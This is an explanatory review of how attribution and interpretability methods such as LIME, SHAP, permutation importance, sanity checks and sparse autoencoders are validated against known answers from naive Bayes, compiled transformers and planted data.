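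## Checking attribution scores against naive Bayes

The log-odds of naive Bayes are a sum, so they can also be used to check attribution methods, which score how much each attribute contributed to one prediction. In the running example, the log-odds for the case (1,1) are −1.386 + 1.386 + 1.386. It seems natural to treat 1.386 as each attribute's true contribution and see whether a method recovers it.

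Researchers have compared three methods in this way. LIME generates variations of a case, gives more weight to the variations closest to it, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values. An attribute's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that attribute becomes known, taken over the possible sets of other known attributes. Local permutation importance replaces one attribute's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output.

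### A benchmark built on log-odds

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, trained logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes on 20 datasets. They gave all three attribution methods the models' log-odds instead of their probabilities. For each test case, they ranked the attributes by the absolute values of their scores and again by the absolute values of their true terms in the log-odds. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

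Permutation importance had the highest average correlation for both classifiers (0.629 for naive Bayes and 0.550 for logistic regression), and SHAP had the lowest (0.401 and 0.396). Some correlations were close to zero or negative. With naive Bayes, SHAP averaged 0.026 on the Haberman dataset and LIME averaged −0.259 on Spambase. With logistic regression, SHAP averaged −0.301 on Insurance.

The order of the methods changed with the measure. LIME came first for both classifiers under cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores, and under Euclidean similarity, which compares their distance. (Two tables in the paper swap the labels of these measures, but LIME leads under both.)

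The results also depended on how the data were prepared. In the main experiment, Rahnama and colleagues standardised numerical attributes to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When they rescaled them by their minimum and maximum instead, LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.497 to 0.150, which put SHAP first. The classifiers' accuracy barely changed. For naive Bayes, the scores of SHAP and permutation importance also hardly changed. Rahnama and colleagues do not establish why only logistic regression was so sensitive.

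### What changed in the journal version

The later article, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023), adds linear regression on 20 further datasets. Its standard is an average rank correlation above 0.7, with a minimum of 0.5. LIME and SHAP met this standard on every regression dataset, but all three methods did much worse on the classifiers than in 2021.

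| Model | Paper | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 2021 | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | 2023 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |
| Logistic regression | 2021 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression | 2023 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Linear regression | 2023 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |

The article concludes that people cannot trust these explanations for high-stakes classification. It no longer supports a ranking of the methods, because they did not differ significantly for either classifier (p = 0.83). For logistic regression, LIME scored best by rank, permutation importance by cosine similarity and SHAP by Euclidean similarity.

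The naive Bayes scores probably fell because the classifiers changed. On the six of the 20 classification datasets that have no categorical attributes, permutation importance has the same score to three decimals in both papers. On the other 14, its average score fell from 0.607 to −0.127. Naive Bayes accuracy also fell on some of these 14 datasets, from 95% to 7% on Insurance and from about 80% to 56% on Adult. Both papers describe the same encoding, with a separate 0/1 column for each category, so something else in the data preparation must have changed.

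SHAP scored 0.920 on linear regression and 0.212 on logistic regression. The shape of the function cannot explain this gap, because LIME and SHAP received log-odds in these experiments, and the log-odds of logistic regression are exactly as linear as the output of linear regression. This contradicts the suggestion by Rahnama and colleagues that the two methods failed on the classifiers because they fit linear models to probabilities.

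### Terms and Shapley values have different baselines

A more basic problem is that SHAP does not try to recover the raw term. With marginal filling, learning attribute $k$ of an additive model always replaces the term's average over the data with the term itself, so the Shapley value is

$$\phi_k = t_k(x_k) - m_k$$

where $m_k$ is that average. Subtracting it can reverse a ranking:

| Attribute | Term | Average term | Shapley value |
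|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The terms rank A first and SHAP ranks B first, and both rankings are correct. A's value is strong evidence for class 1, but most cases have similar evidence from A, so it does little to distinguish this case from the average. The benchmark would give SHAP a rank correlation of −1 here, although the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.53.

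The same thing happens in the running example. For the case (1,0), the terms are 1.386 and −1.386, which are equal in absolute size. Subtracting the average term, −0.499, gives Shapley values of 1.885 and −0.887, so SHAP ranks the first attribute higher.

LIME estimates another quantity. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a coefficient of its linear model is a slope, and they convert it to a contribution by multiplying it by the attribute's distance from its mean. This gives the Shapley value if the term is straight, but generally not if it is curved. For example, suppose the earlier term is $-0.693 + 0.375x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and the classes are equally common. At $x = 2$, the term is 0.807 and the Shapley value is 0.563. The slope is 1.5, so a LIME model that fitted the curve perfectly around this point would give a contribution of 3.0.

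In both papers, the formula for permutation importance is the average output after replacement minus the original output. For an additive model this is $m_k - t_k(x_k)$, which is the Shapley value with the opposite sign. Since the benchmark ranks absolute sizes, SHAP and permutation importance should get identical scores if they use the same background rows. In 2021 they did so for naive Bayes on three datasets, but on Haberman SHAP scored 0.026 and permutation importance scored 0.877. Haberman has only three attributes, and so eight possible sets of known attributes, which means that sampling too few sets cannot explain the gap. Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that a non-additive method beat SHAP. The formulas imply that the gap came from the set-up or the software.

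### The likely reply, and what it leaves standing

Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that many decompositions add up to the same prediction. They answer that theirs is "the *only* decomposition that the model uses" to produce the log-odds. In the journal article, they also criticise measures that replace an attribute with its average, because these make an attribute near its average appear unimportant. They could also argue that a true contribution should not depend on what other cases look like.

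This reply is somewhat persuasive for naive Bayes, because a term has a natural zero: it equals 0 when the observed value is equally likely in both classes. But the formula alone does not make the decomposition unique, since adding 1 to every value of one term and subtracting 1 from the prior term leaves all predictions unchanged. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) adds that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation when its components are correlated.

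The reply is much weaker for logistic regression, because its terms depend on the units of the features. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.5 for each degree Celsius of body temperature. At 37°C the term is 18.5. In Fahrenheit, the same model has a coefficient of 0.278 and a term of 27.4, and its intercept changes to keep the predictions the same. The Shapley value is the same in both units.

This helps explain the puzzle about data preparation. Each scaling method puts zero in a different place, such as the mean, minimum or median, which changes the supposed truth for logistic regression. The terms of Gaussian naive Bayes stay the same because changing units multiplies the densities of both classes by the same factor.

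The choice of baseline may also account for many of SHAP's low scores. After standardisation, the terms of logistic regression average 0, so SHAP should recover them almost perfectly. On the five two-class datasets with only numerical attributes, its 2021 scores ranged from 0.244 to 0.898. When the scaling put the median at 0, they ranged from 0.924 to 0.985. One would expect this pattern if SHAP had used a typical case near the median as its reference, instead of averaging over all the data. If Spambase's attributes are strongly skewed, this would also explain why its score rose from 0.244 to 0.967.

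Several comparisons avoid the baseline problem:

- Subtract $m_k$ from each term, using SHAP's own background rows, before comparing the term with SHAP. In the example above, both lists are then 0.1 and 1.0.
- Compare two cases. In the running example, the first attribute's Shapley value is 1.885 when the attribute is 1 and −0.887 when it is 0. The difference is 2.773, the same as for the terms.
- Rank the cases by one attribute's signed scores. Subtracting a constant cannot change that order.
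- Check the total. The Shapley values plus the average log-odds must equal the log-odds of the case.

The benchmark ranks each case's attributes by their raw terms, which is a fair test of SHAP only if each attribute's term averages 0 over SHAP's background rows.

Naive Bayes can also be used to check versions of LIME that switch attributes on and off and fit a linear regression to the resulting samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that SHAP's sampling method is a special case of this regression, and that different sample weights generally give different scores. For an additive model with marginal filling, the scores should be the same under any weighting, because a linear model fits every sample perfectly. If they change, the likely cause is a penalty on large coefficients or a feature-selection step.

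### Matching effects before comparing them

Carmichael and Scheirer account for the baseline by adding the average of each true contribution back to SHAP's score before comparing it with the truth. They also undo LIME's scaling and multiply its coefficients by the attribute values. In a workshop version of the work, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), they argue that raw regression coefficients, which earlier studies had used as the truth, are inappropriate for judging LIME and SHAP.

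The framework also covers models with interactions. If a model contains a joint effect of attributes 1 and 2, no true score exists for either attribute alone. The MatchEffects algorithm links a model's effect to an explanation's effect whenever they share an attribute, then compares the model's total contribution with the explanation's within each connected group. If the model's joint effect contributes 3 and an explainer assigns the two attributes scores of 1 and 2, the totals agree.

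Under this rule, an explainer could assign the whole prediction to one effect of all the attributes, and the totals would always match. To catch this, a second measure divides the number of attributes that two linked effects share by the number that appear in either. The result is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 in the example with two attributes, and 0.1 if an explainer combines ten separate effects into one.

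Carmichael and Scheirer applied the framework to 2,000 random formulas. SHAP came closest to the truth, but every method got worse as the number of attributes and interactions grew. Each method's average covers a different set of formulas, because SHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%, mostly the simpler ones when there were many attributes.

They also trained additive models and sums of small neural networks on house prices, criminal reoffending and credit. SHAP's average cosine distance from the truth (0 is perfect) was at most 0.003 in all six combinations of model and dataset. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949, and partial dependence's from 0.278 to 0.821. SHAP did much worse in the other benchmark, and this contrast supports the view that the baseline caused much of the trouble there.

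Adding the average back gives SHAP part of the answer. If a broken version of SHAP returned 0 for both A and B, its corrected scores would be 0.9 and −0.5. Their cosine distance from the true terms would be 0.44, which is better than the 1 expected from an unrelated direction. Subtracting the averages from the true terms instead would expose the failure, because the broken scores would remain 0. The Euclidean distance is the same with either correction.

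The workshop paper answers the question in its title with a nuanced "no". It also finds that scores whose total predicts the model's output well can still be wrong for individual attributes. In the running example, an explainer could credit one attribute with both contributions and the other with none without changing the total.

### Exact Shapley values

In *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) derive the formula $t_k(x_k) - m_k$ for naive Bayes, with an optional weight for each attribute. The formula needs only the table for each term and the frequency of each value. They computed the scores for all 48,842 cases of the Adult dataset in under 10 seconds. SHAP's general-purpose estimator took about 12 seconds for a single case of a much smaller dataset.

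Lemaire and colleagues compare these values with the raw terms, called the weight of evidence in this setting. On ten datasets, the average Kendall rank correlation was between 0.82 and 1.00. This suggests the baseline often matters less than in the example of A and B. But their classifier selected and weighted the attributes, and the shared weights may have produced much of the agreement. Lemaire and colleagues also appear to have ranked signed scores, which hides disagreements about absolute size. In the case (1,0), for example, both methods rank the positive attribute above the negative one.

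The formula is exact for marginal filling. Lemaire and colleagues start from conditional averages and justify the simplification by the independence of the attributes within each class. That independence is not enough, because the attributes can still be dependent when the classes are pooled. For the case (1,0) in the running example, the formula gives 1.885 and −0.887, while conditional filling gives 2.252 and −1.254. With two attributes, an analyst can calculate both by hand. For larger problems, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that exact computation becomes intractable when the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution instead of being fully independent.

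### Sets of attributes that guarantee a prediction

Formal explanations give a minimal sufficient set of attribute values instead of scores. These values guarantee the predicted class whatever the other attributes are, and dropping any of them would remove that guarantee. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) show in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that a computer can find one such set for naive Bayes in little more time than it takes to sort the attributes. Earlier exact algorithms could take exponential time.

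Izza and Marques-Silva, in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, give an example in which the attributes are whether a listener likes each of five radio stations. For one listener, the log-odds are 9.22 in favour of the predicted class. The last column shows how far they would fall if an attribute took its least favourable value. (The Shapley values follow from the example's probabilities.)

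| Attribute | Term | Shapley value | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 (each) | 3.46 | 5.64 | 6.42 |
| 2 | 2.94 | 5.06 | 5.89 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 2.48 |

If attributes 3 and 4 are free to vary, the log-odds can fall by at most 5.71, to 3.51, so the prediction cannot change. Freeing any third attribute could reverse it. Attributes 1, 2 and 5 therefore form a sufficient set. This example has five such sets of three attributes. Attribute 3 belongs to three of them and attribute 4 to only one, although both the terms and the Shapley values rank attribute 4 higher. Here too, neither ranking is wrong, because the scores describe this listener's actual values, while the sets depend on how far other values could lower the log-odds.

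These sets allow an exact test without a baseline, in which an analyst checks whether a method's highest-scoring attributes guarantee the prediction. A guarantee can require many attributes, so Izza and Marques-Silva also study sets that preserve the prediction with a chosen probability, treating all combinations of the free attributes as equally likely. Fixing only attributes 1 and 5 preserves the prediction in seven of the eight combinations, or 87.5%.

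### Recent tests that use additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg's *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* establishes a correspondence between Shapley values and additive models. *InstaSHAP* (2025) turns a related result into a practical test, in which an analyst trains an additive model on the same data as the opaque model. SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset if the additive model can match the opaque model's accuracy or predictions, but the analyst should be wary of them if it can't.

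When naive Bayes is the model being explained, it would pass this test by construction. The Haberman result shows that a particular SHAP run can still differ greatly from what an analyst expects. The InstaSHAP test is therefore better for deciding whether one score per attribute can describe a model than for checking whether the software calculated those scores correctly.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) instead try to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation. They turn each attribute's scores into a curve, shift the curve to an average of 0, add the curves together and fit only a constant. They then measure how well the total predicts the model's output on new cases. The baseline doesn't affect the result because the constant restores whatever the shift removed. For the log-odds of naive Bayes, each partial dependence curve equals that attribute's term plus a constant, so the reconstruction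 should be perfect.

Across 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, the best method depended on whether the attributes were independent. Partial dependence was slightly better than SHAP when they were, as the theory predicts, while SHAP did best on real data with dependent attributes. The paper also tested six quality measures on deliberately damaged explanations. Measures that reward simple or sparse explanations gave better scores to the damaged versions, and the infidelity measure failed to detect shuffled attribution scores.

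The reconstruction can miss errors in individual cases. To draw SHAP's curve for an attribute, Selbæk and Hammer average the attribute's scores over cases with similar values. If a faulty program added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, averaging 100 cases would reduce that standard deviation to 0.1, and the rebuilt predictions could still look good. With naive Bayes, an analyst can catch this fault by comparing each score with $t_k(x_k) - m_k$ before averaging.

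## How far known answers can validate explanations of larger models

Every check so far has used a model whose correct explanation an analyst can work out. People mostly want explanations of models where nobody can do this, such as language models with billions of parameters. Researchers can therefore check a method against known answers only on models that hardly need explaining, and they have to argue that the results also apply to larger models.

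### From a simple model to a complex one

The argument has four premises:

1. The answer that the researcher takes as correct for the simple model is correct.
2. The method gives that answer.
3. The method's calculations work the same way on the complex model.
4. Nobody adjusted the method until it passed this particular test.

Naive Bayes suits the first premise because its formula gives the correct answer. The third premise is the weakest, since a change of architecture alone can make it false. Integrated Hessians, for example, relies on second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are 0 almost everywhere and the method misses its interactions, as Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) point out in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Users often have to modify the network before applying the method. A perfect score on Gaussian naive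 Bayes would not reveal this problem, because that model's log-odds are smooth.

Some methods can't be tested on a simple model. Guided Backpropagation, which draws heat maps of the important parts of an image, changes how gradients pass through ReLU units. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues left it out of their analysis of a linear model, which has no such units.

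The number of attributes also limits what a small test can validate. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, but the words of a 1,000-word text form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing interaction indices can handle only about 20 inputs. On a long text, a method has to search for interactions instead of scoring every pair, and a test on ten attributes does not cover that search.

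Large models can also combine many inputs at once. Suppose three words raise a model's output by 3 when all of them are present and have no effect otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1, so adding up the values predicts an output of 1 when one word is present and 2 when two are, but the real output is 0 in both cases. $R^2$, a common measure of prediction accuracy, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It is −0.90 over the eight combinations of these words, compared with exactly 1 for naive Bayes log-odds with baseline filling. The Shapley values are correct for both models, but they describe how the model behaves when words are missing only for naive Bayes.

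The naive Bayes control also does not test whether methods that read a network's internal activity can separate the concepts its units represent. Naive Bayes keeps each term in its own table, while a neural network may spread one concept over many units and use the same unit for several concepts.

The fourth premise can fail even if nobody deliberately tunes a method. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that if three inputs interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. In two tasks, removing one input from one of the strongest interactions left a set that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. The ProxySPEX method uses this pattern to find interactions with about a tenth of the queries that SPEX needs. Naive Bayes fits the pattern trivially because it has no interactions.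 The first joint table in the positive controls does not fit it, because its two attributes interact but have no separate effects. The paper reports that the method's boosted trees do worse on such functions. A researcher who tested ProxySPEX only on naive Bayes and hierarchical functions would get too favourable a result.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A method that is supposed to work on any classifier has to work on naive Bayes. A wrong answer there disproves the claim, provided the analyst has checked that the expected answer is correct, but a right answer shows only that the method works in one easy case among very many.

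Suppose half of all new methods are sound on large models. Sound methods pass a simple test 95% of the time, and unsound ones pass it 60% of the time because the test is easy. A pass then raises the probability that a method is sound from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

This reasoning assumes that sound methods rarely fail the simple test, which is false if the test violates a stated assumption of the method. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail unless a small number of interactions drive the output. It would fail on a test function with thousands of equally strong interactions, but this matters only if real language models behave like that function. If sound and unsound methods both passed such a test 60% of the time, a failure would be no evidence that a method is unsound. The developer then has to show separately that the models of interest satisfy the assumption.

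### Formulas, planted rules and compiled programs

Researchers get known answers from several sources, the simplest of which is a readable formula. Baniecki and colleagues use $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, where the first attribute has an individual effect and the second matters only through the interaction $I = x_1x_2^2$. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Hessians gives the second attribute an individual effect of $4I/9$, although it has none. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, this is 1.78 out of a total output of 5. A test on Naive Bayes could never reveal this error, because $I$ is 0 in every additive model.

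Baniecki and colleagues correct it by measuring how much one attribute changes another's attribution score. They hold the second attribute at its actual value and treat its score as the payoff of a game among the other attributes. When the others are at their baseline, the second attribute's score is 0, so its individual effect is also 0.

They also study a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that has learned to add integers. They fault Integrated Hessians for giving a minus sign an effect of its own, since a minus sign should have none until a number follows it. That is true of arithmetic, but the trained network may have learned something else. A formula avoids this doubt but is far simpler than the models people want to explain. Carmichael and Scheirer, writing about transparent models in general, acknowledge that their comparison would become inconsequential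 for a model that combines all its attributes in one effect, as most deep networks do.

Data with a planted rule is a second source of known answers. The earlier examples planted interactions between pairs of attributes, and even there the supposed truth can be wrong. Rahul and colleagues built their test data from the language models' own answers so that the controls would resemble the real audit. Addis almost never reported a false interaction on continuous answers, but on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale it reported at least one in 20% of datasets, compared with at least 73% for every published alternative.

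Rounding creates interactions. If the average answer is 3.0 and each of two identities adds 0.3, the four answers are 3.0, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.6. They round to 3, 3, 3 and 4, which have a mixed difference of 1. Some of the reports counted as false may therefore describe the rounded data correctly.

When a network has to learn the planted rule, the researcher also needs to show that it did, and accuracy can sometimes prove this. In the first joint table at $d = 0.15$, the rule "class 1 if the attributes agree" is right in 80% of cases. A classifier that adds up one-attribute terms can follow the rule for at most three of the four combinations, so it is right in at most 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases. A network that does clearly better than 65% on new cases must combine the two attributes.

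But the proof covers only the labels, so the mixed difference of the network's log-odds could be 2 or 20 instead of the table's 5.545. The proof also requires that the data contain no other way to predict the label. If a third attribute recorded whether the first two agree, a network could reach 80% accuracy from that attribute alone, and a detector would be right to find no interaction.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the same idea to images. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy. In a harder task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group of five classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy, compared with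 about 20% for guessing. The heat maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

Yona and Greenfeld argue that high accuracy is possible only if the network attends to one object and ignores the other. It is convincing that the network must attend to one object, but it need not ignore the other, because it could recognise the baboon in order to work out where the espresso is. In that case, a heat map that showed only the espresso would be incomplete but would still pass the test. Any trained network might solve a planted task in a way that wasn't intended, as the network in the F6 benchmark did when it replaced a three-way interaction with three separate curves.

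Compiling a network from a written program removes this doubt, because the program is the correct explanation of the network. *Tracr* (2023) translates programs in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, into a transformer's weights. The one-unit network for which NID gave a misleading result earlier is a small example of the same approach, since it has hand-chosen weights that compute a known sum.

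Writing enough programs takes a lot of work. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 of them. GPT-4-turbo, given 20 examples and five attempts per program, wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly, and people had to write the rest. Current models could probably write far more of them, so a shortage of programs should no longer be the main obstacle.

The lack of realism is a more lasting problem. The Tracr paper concedes that nobody is likely to ever compile a full language model this way. Tracr also gives each of a program's variables its own place in the network, which training does not do. A method that works only on networks with this tidy layout would still pass a test on Tracr models.

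### Randomised models

Randomisation provides a negative control for networks of any size. Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In the first test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it did no better than chance on new images. An explanation that stays the same in either test cannot depend on what the network learned.

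Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network, passed. Guided Backpropagation and a GradCAM variant built on it failed, because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. People could easily mistake such outlines for evidence about the network.

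For methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the result depended on whether signs were included. For example, an input of (10, 1, 0.1) with random gradients of (0.5, −0.8, 0.6) and (−0.7, 0.4, 0.9) gives products of (5, −0.8, 0.06) and (−7, 0.4, 0.09). The two explanations rank the features identically by absolute size, because the input values differ in size much more than the gradients do. With signs included, the rankings are reversed. In the experiments with real networks, the rank correlation for these methods stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored signs and fell to about 0 when they included them.

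Yona and Greenfeld object that the original tasks made failure likely. In an ordinary picture of a digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct map of the trained network may resemble the map of a random one. They trained another network to detect whether the bottom half of the picture was missing. For that network, Guided Backpropagation gave a map clearly different from the one for random weights, so at least part of its failure on the original tasks came from the tasks themselves.

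Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems. First, noise gets an excellent score. One measure of how much two maps $A$ and $B$ resemble each other, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch of the image, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method returns random dots, the covariance is about 0. With variances of 0.05 and the usual constant of 0.0009, the factor is 0.009, where identical maps would give 1. The maps appear highly sensitive to the network although they contain no information about it.

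Second, randomising the upper layers can leave much of the model intact, because some networks have connections that carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should then also remain similar. The same would happen if someone replaced one term of a ten-attribute naive Bayes classifier with random numbers, because the contributions of the other nine attributes would not change.

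Despite these objections, a method that ignores the model entirely still fails a basic requirement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. But the objections do rule out ranking methods by how much their maps change. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) notes that methods which use only a model's outputs pass by design, since randomising the model changes those outputs. SHAP and LIME are such methods, so passing is little evidence that their scores are right.

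### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Researchers have run similar controls on the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a language model's internal activity. A common test has one language model describe a feature in words, then checks whether a model can predict from that description where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on features from trained and randomised transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the two sets of features scored about equally well.

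The test does not pass everything, since scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual representation. Another measure separated trained from randomised models. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in randomised models.

The high scores for random transformers may not be false positives. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already in the text, which a sparse autoencoder may then describe correctly. A random network is therefore a less certain negative control than naive Bayes. Even so, the result shows that a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

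In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added a positive control. They generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on it, giving each the correct number of features and the correct level of activity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features.

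When all features were equally common, the fourth kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. One of the others recovered only 3 of 3,200 features but reproduced about 67% of the variance. Nobody could have told success from almost total failure just by checking how well the autoencoders reproduced the activity. The artificial features were active independently of each other, unlike real ones, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder.

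Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so one study compared trained autoencoders with versions that could not fully learn. The best of the limited versions scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predicted activity, while the trained autoencoders scored 0.90. The limited and trained versions scored 0.69 and 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

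The "random" baseline starts from random directions but can adjust them, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at a right angle to almost any useful one. Within the 0.8 limit, it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, so the baseline can learn a good deal despite its name.

Versions with completely frozen directions are a cleaner control. They reproduced 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained versions, and on editing facts they scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74. Both measures therefore respond to learning. Learning made little difference to concept detection, and at one setting the frozen and fully trained versions both scored 0.70, perhaps because with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

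### Interactions and planted facts in language models

SPEX masks different combinations of words in a text, records how the language model's output changes, and searches for a small set of interactions that accounts for the changes. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, it identifies "never fails" as a positive combination, while methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. Kang and colleagues validated SPEX in three ways. They measured how well the interactions predicted the output under 10,000 new random masks, how much the output changed when they removed the inputs SPEX ranked as most important, and how often its interactions matched the sentences people had marked as necessary to answer a question. SPEX predicted outputs up to 20% better than methods that score single words, and it recovered more of the marked sentences than other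 interaction methods.

None of the three tests compares the reported interactions with the model's real ones. The marked sentences show what a person needs to answer the question, but the model might have memorized the answer or might guess it from one sentence. A correct explanation would then not match the marks.

Predicting masked outputs is a stricter test, but different interactions can make identical predictions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) explains language models by AND interactions, which act when all the words in a set are present, and OR interactions, which act when at least one is. It cites a proof that these interactions can reproduce the model's output for every possible mask. For two words or attributes that equal 1 when present and 0 when masked,

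$$x_1 + x_2 = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)$$

The naive Bayes log-odds of the running example can therefore be written in two ways, as $-4.159 + 2.773x_1 + 2.773x_2$ or as $-4.159$ plus an OR interaction of 2.773 and an AND interaction of 2.773. Both versions give the correct log-odds for all four masks. They have the same number of terms of the same size, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation. Only the first describes how naive Bayes works. Testing predicted outputs could not distinguish the two versions, but running such a method on naive Bayes would show which one it reports.

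Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to explain an error by GPT-4o mini. In a changed version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from five people, and the question is whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem. This explanation is plausible, much like ASTRID's grouping of political issues. Replacing "trolley" with "cart" throughout and asking again would be a simple test.

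Facts planted in the training data provide more reliable known answers. Data attribution methods try to identify the training documents behind a model's answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains language models further on invented facts, so that only known documents can be the source of a correct answer. Methods did worse when several documents contained the same fact or when the data included misleading ones. The relevant evidence was concentrated in a few words of each document, and averaging over the whole document diluted it. Using only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

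Because of the fourth premise, a gain this large on the benchmark that suggested the change needs confirmation on a second benchmark. Models may also store facts from a short round of extra training differently from facts that appeared many times in their original training.

### Checks that need no known answer

Researchers can avoid generalizing from simple models to complex ones by testing an explanation directly on the model of interest. If the explanation identifies the important parts, removing them should change the output. A correct explanation should also help with some practical task.

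Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads, the components that move information between words, to keep in an 8-billion-parameter language model. They compared the result with a method that ignores interactions and with the best of 5,000 random choices. The model answered more test questions correctly with the heads ProxySPEX kept than with either alternative. The random choices are a valuable comparison because they show how easy the task was. The result supports the claim that interactions between heads matter, but a selection can be useful even if some of the reported interactions aren't real.

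Such checks also depend on technical choices. The MIB benchmark scores a method by how well a model performs a task using only the components the method selects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports average scores from 0.15 to 0.47 for methods based on gradients. One method's score rises from 0.29 to 0.47 when it calculates gradients at 10 steps between two inputs, and using 30 steps brings no further gain. Testing only the first version would have greatly underestimated the method.

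Different checks can also disagree. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test but did much better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the network's prediction. Neither result shows which map is correct. A map that outlines objects may predict the effect of blurring well just because networks usually respond to objects. Blurred images also differ from anything the network was trained on.

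Some explanations come from the model itself. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a language model a question together with outside information and asks it to list what it relied on. It then compares the list with the measured influence of each piece of information. The model may omit something that influenced its answer or name something that did not, and these two kinds of error correspond to the two controls. This check requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings, but it does not show how the information affected the answer.

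Removing one thing at a time can miss the influence of redundant information. If two documents support the same answer, removing either one may change nothing, so neither would seem to have any influence. *Did the Model Use That?* mostly avoids this case by supplying one piece of information, or a few that support conflicting answers. To detect redundancy, a researcher also has to remove both documents together, as in the four-corner comparison.

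Rahul and colleagues tested Addis on data with known interactions, then used it to audit 13 language models. They checked its findings by changing a fictional person's identities while keeping everything else fixed. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation, the largest in every model, appeared again in all 13. They also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 models, which Addis had missed because the original sample contained too few relevant people. When they reworded the prompt, the same attributes still interacted, but the direction of the interactions depended on the wording.
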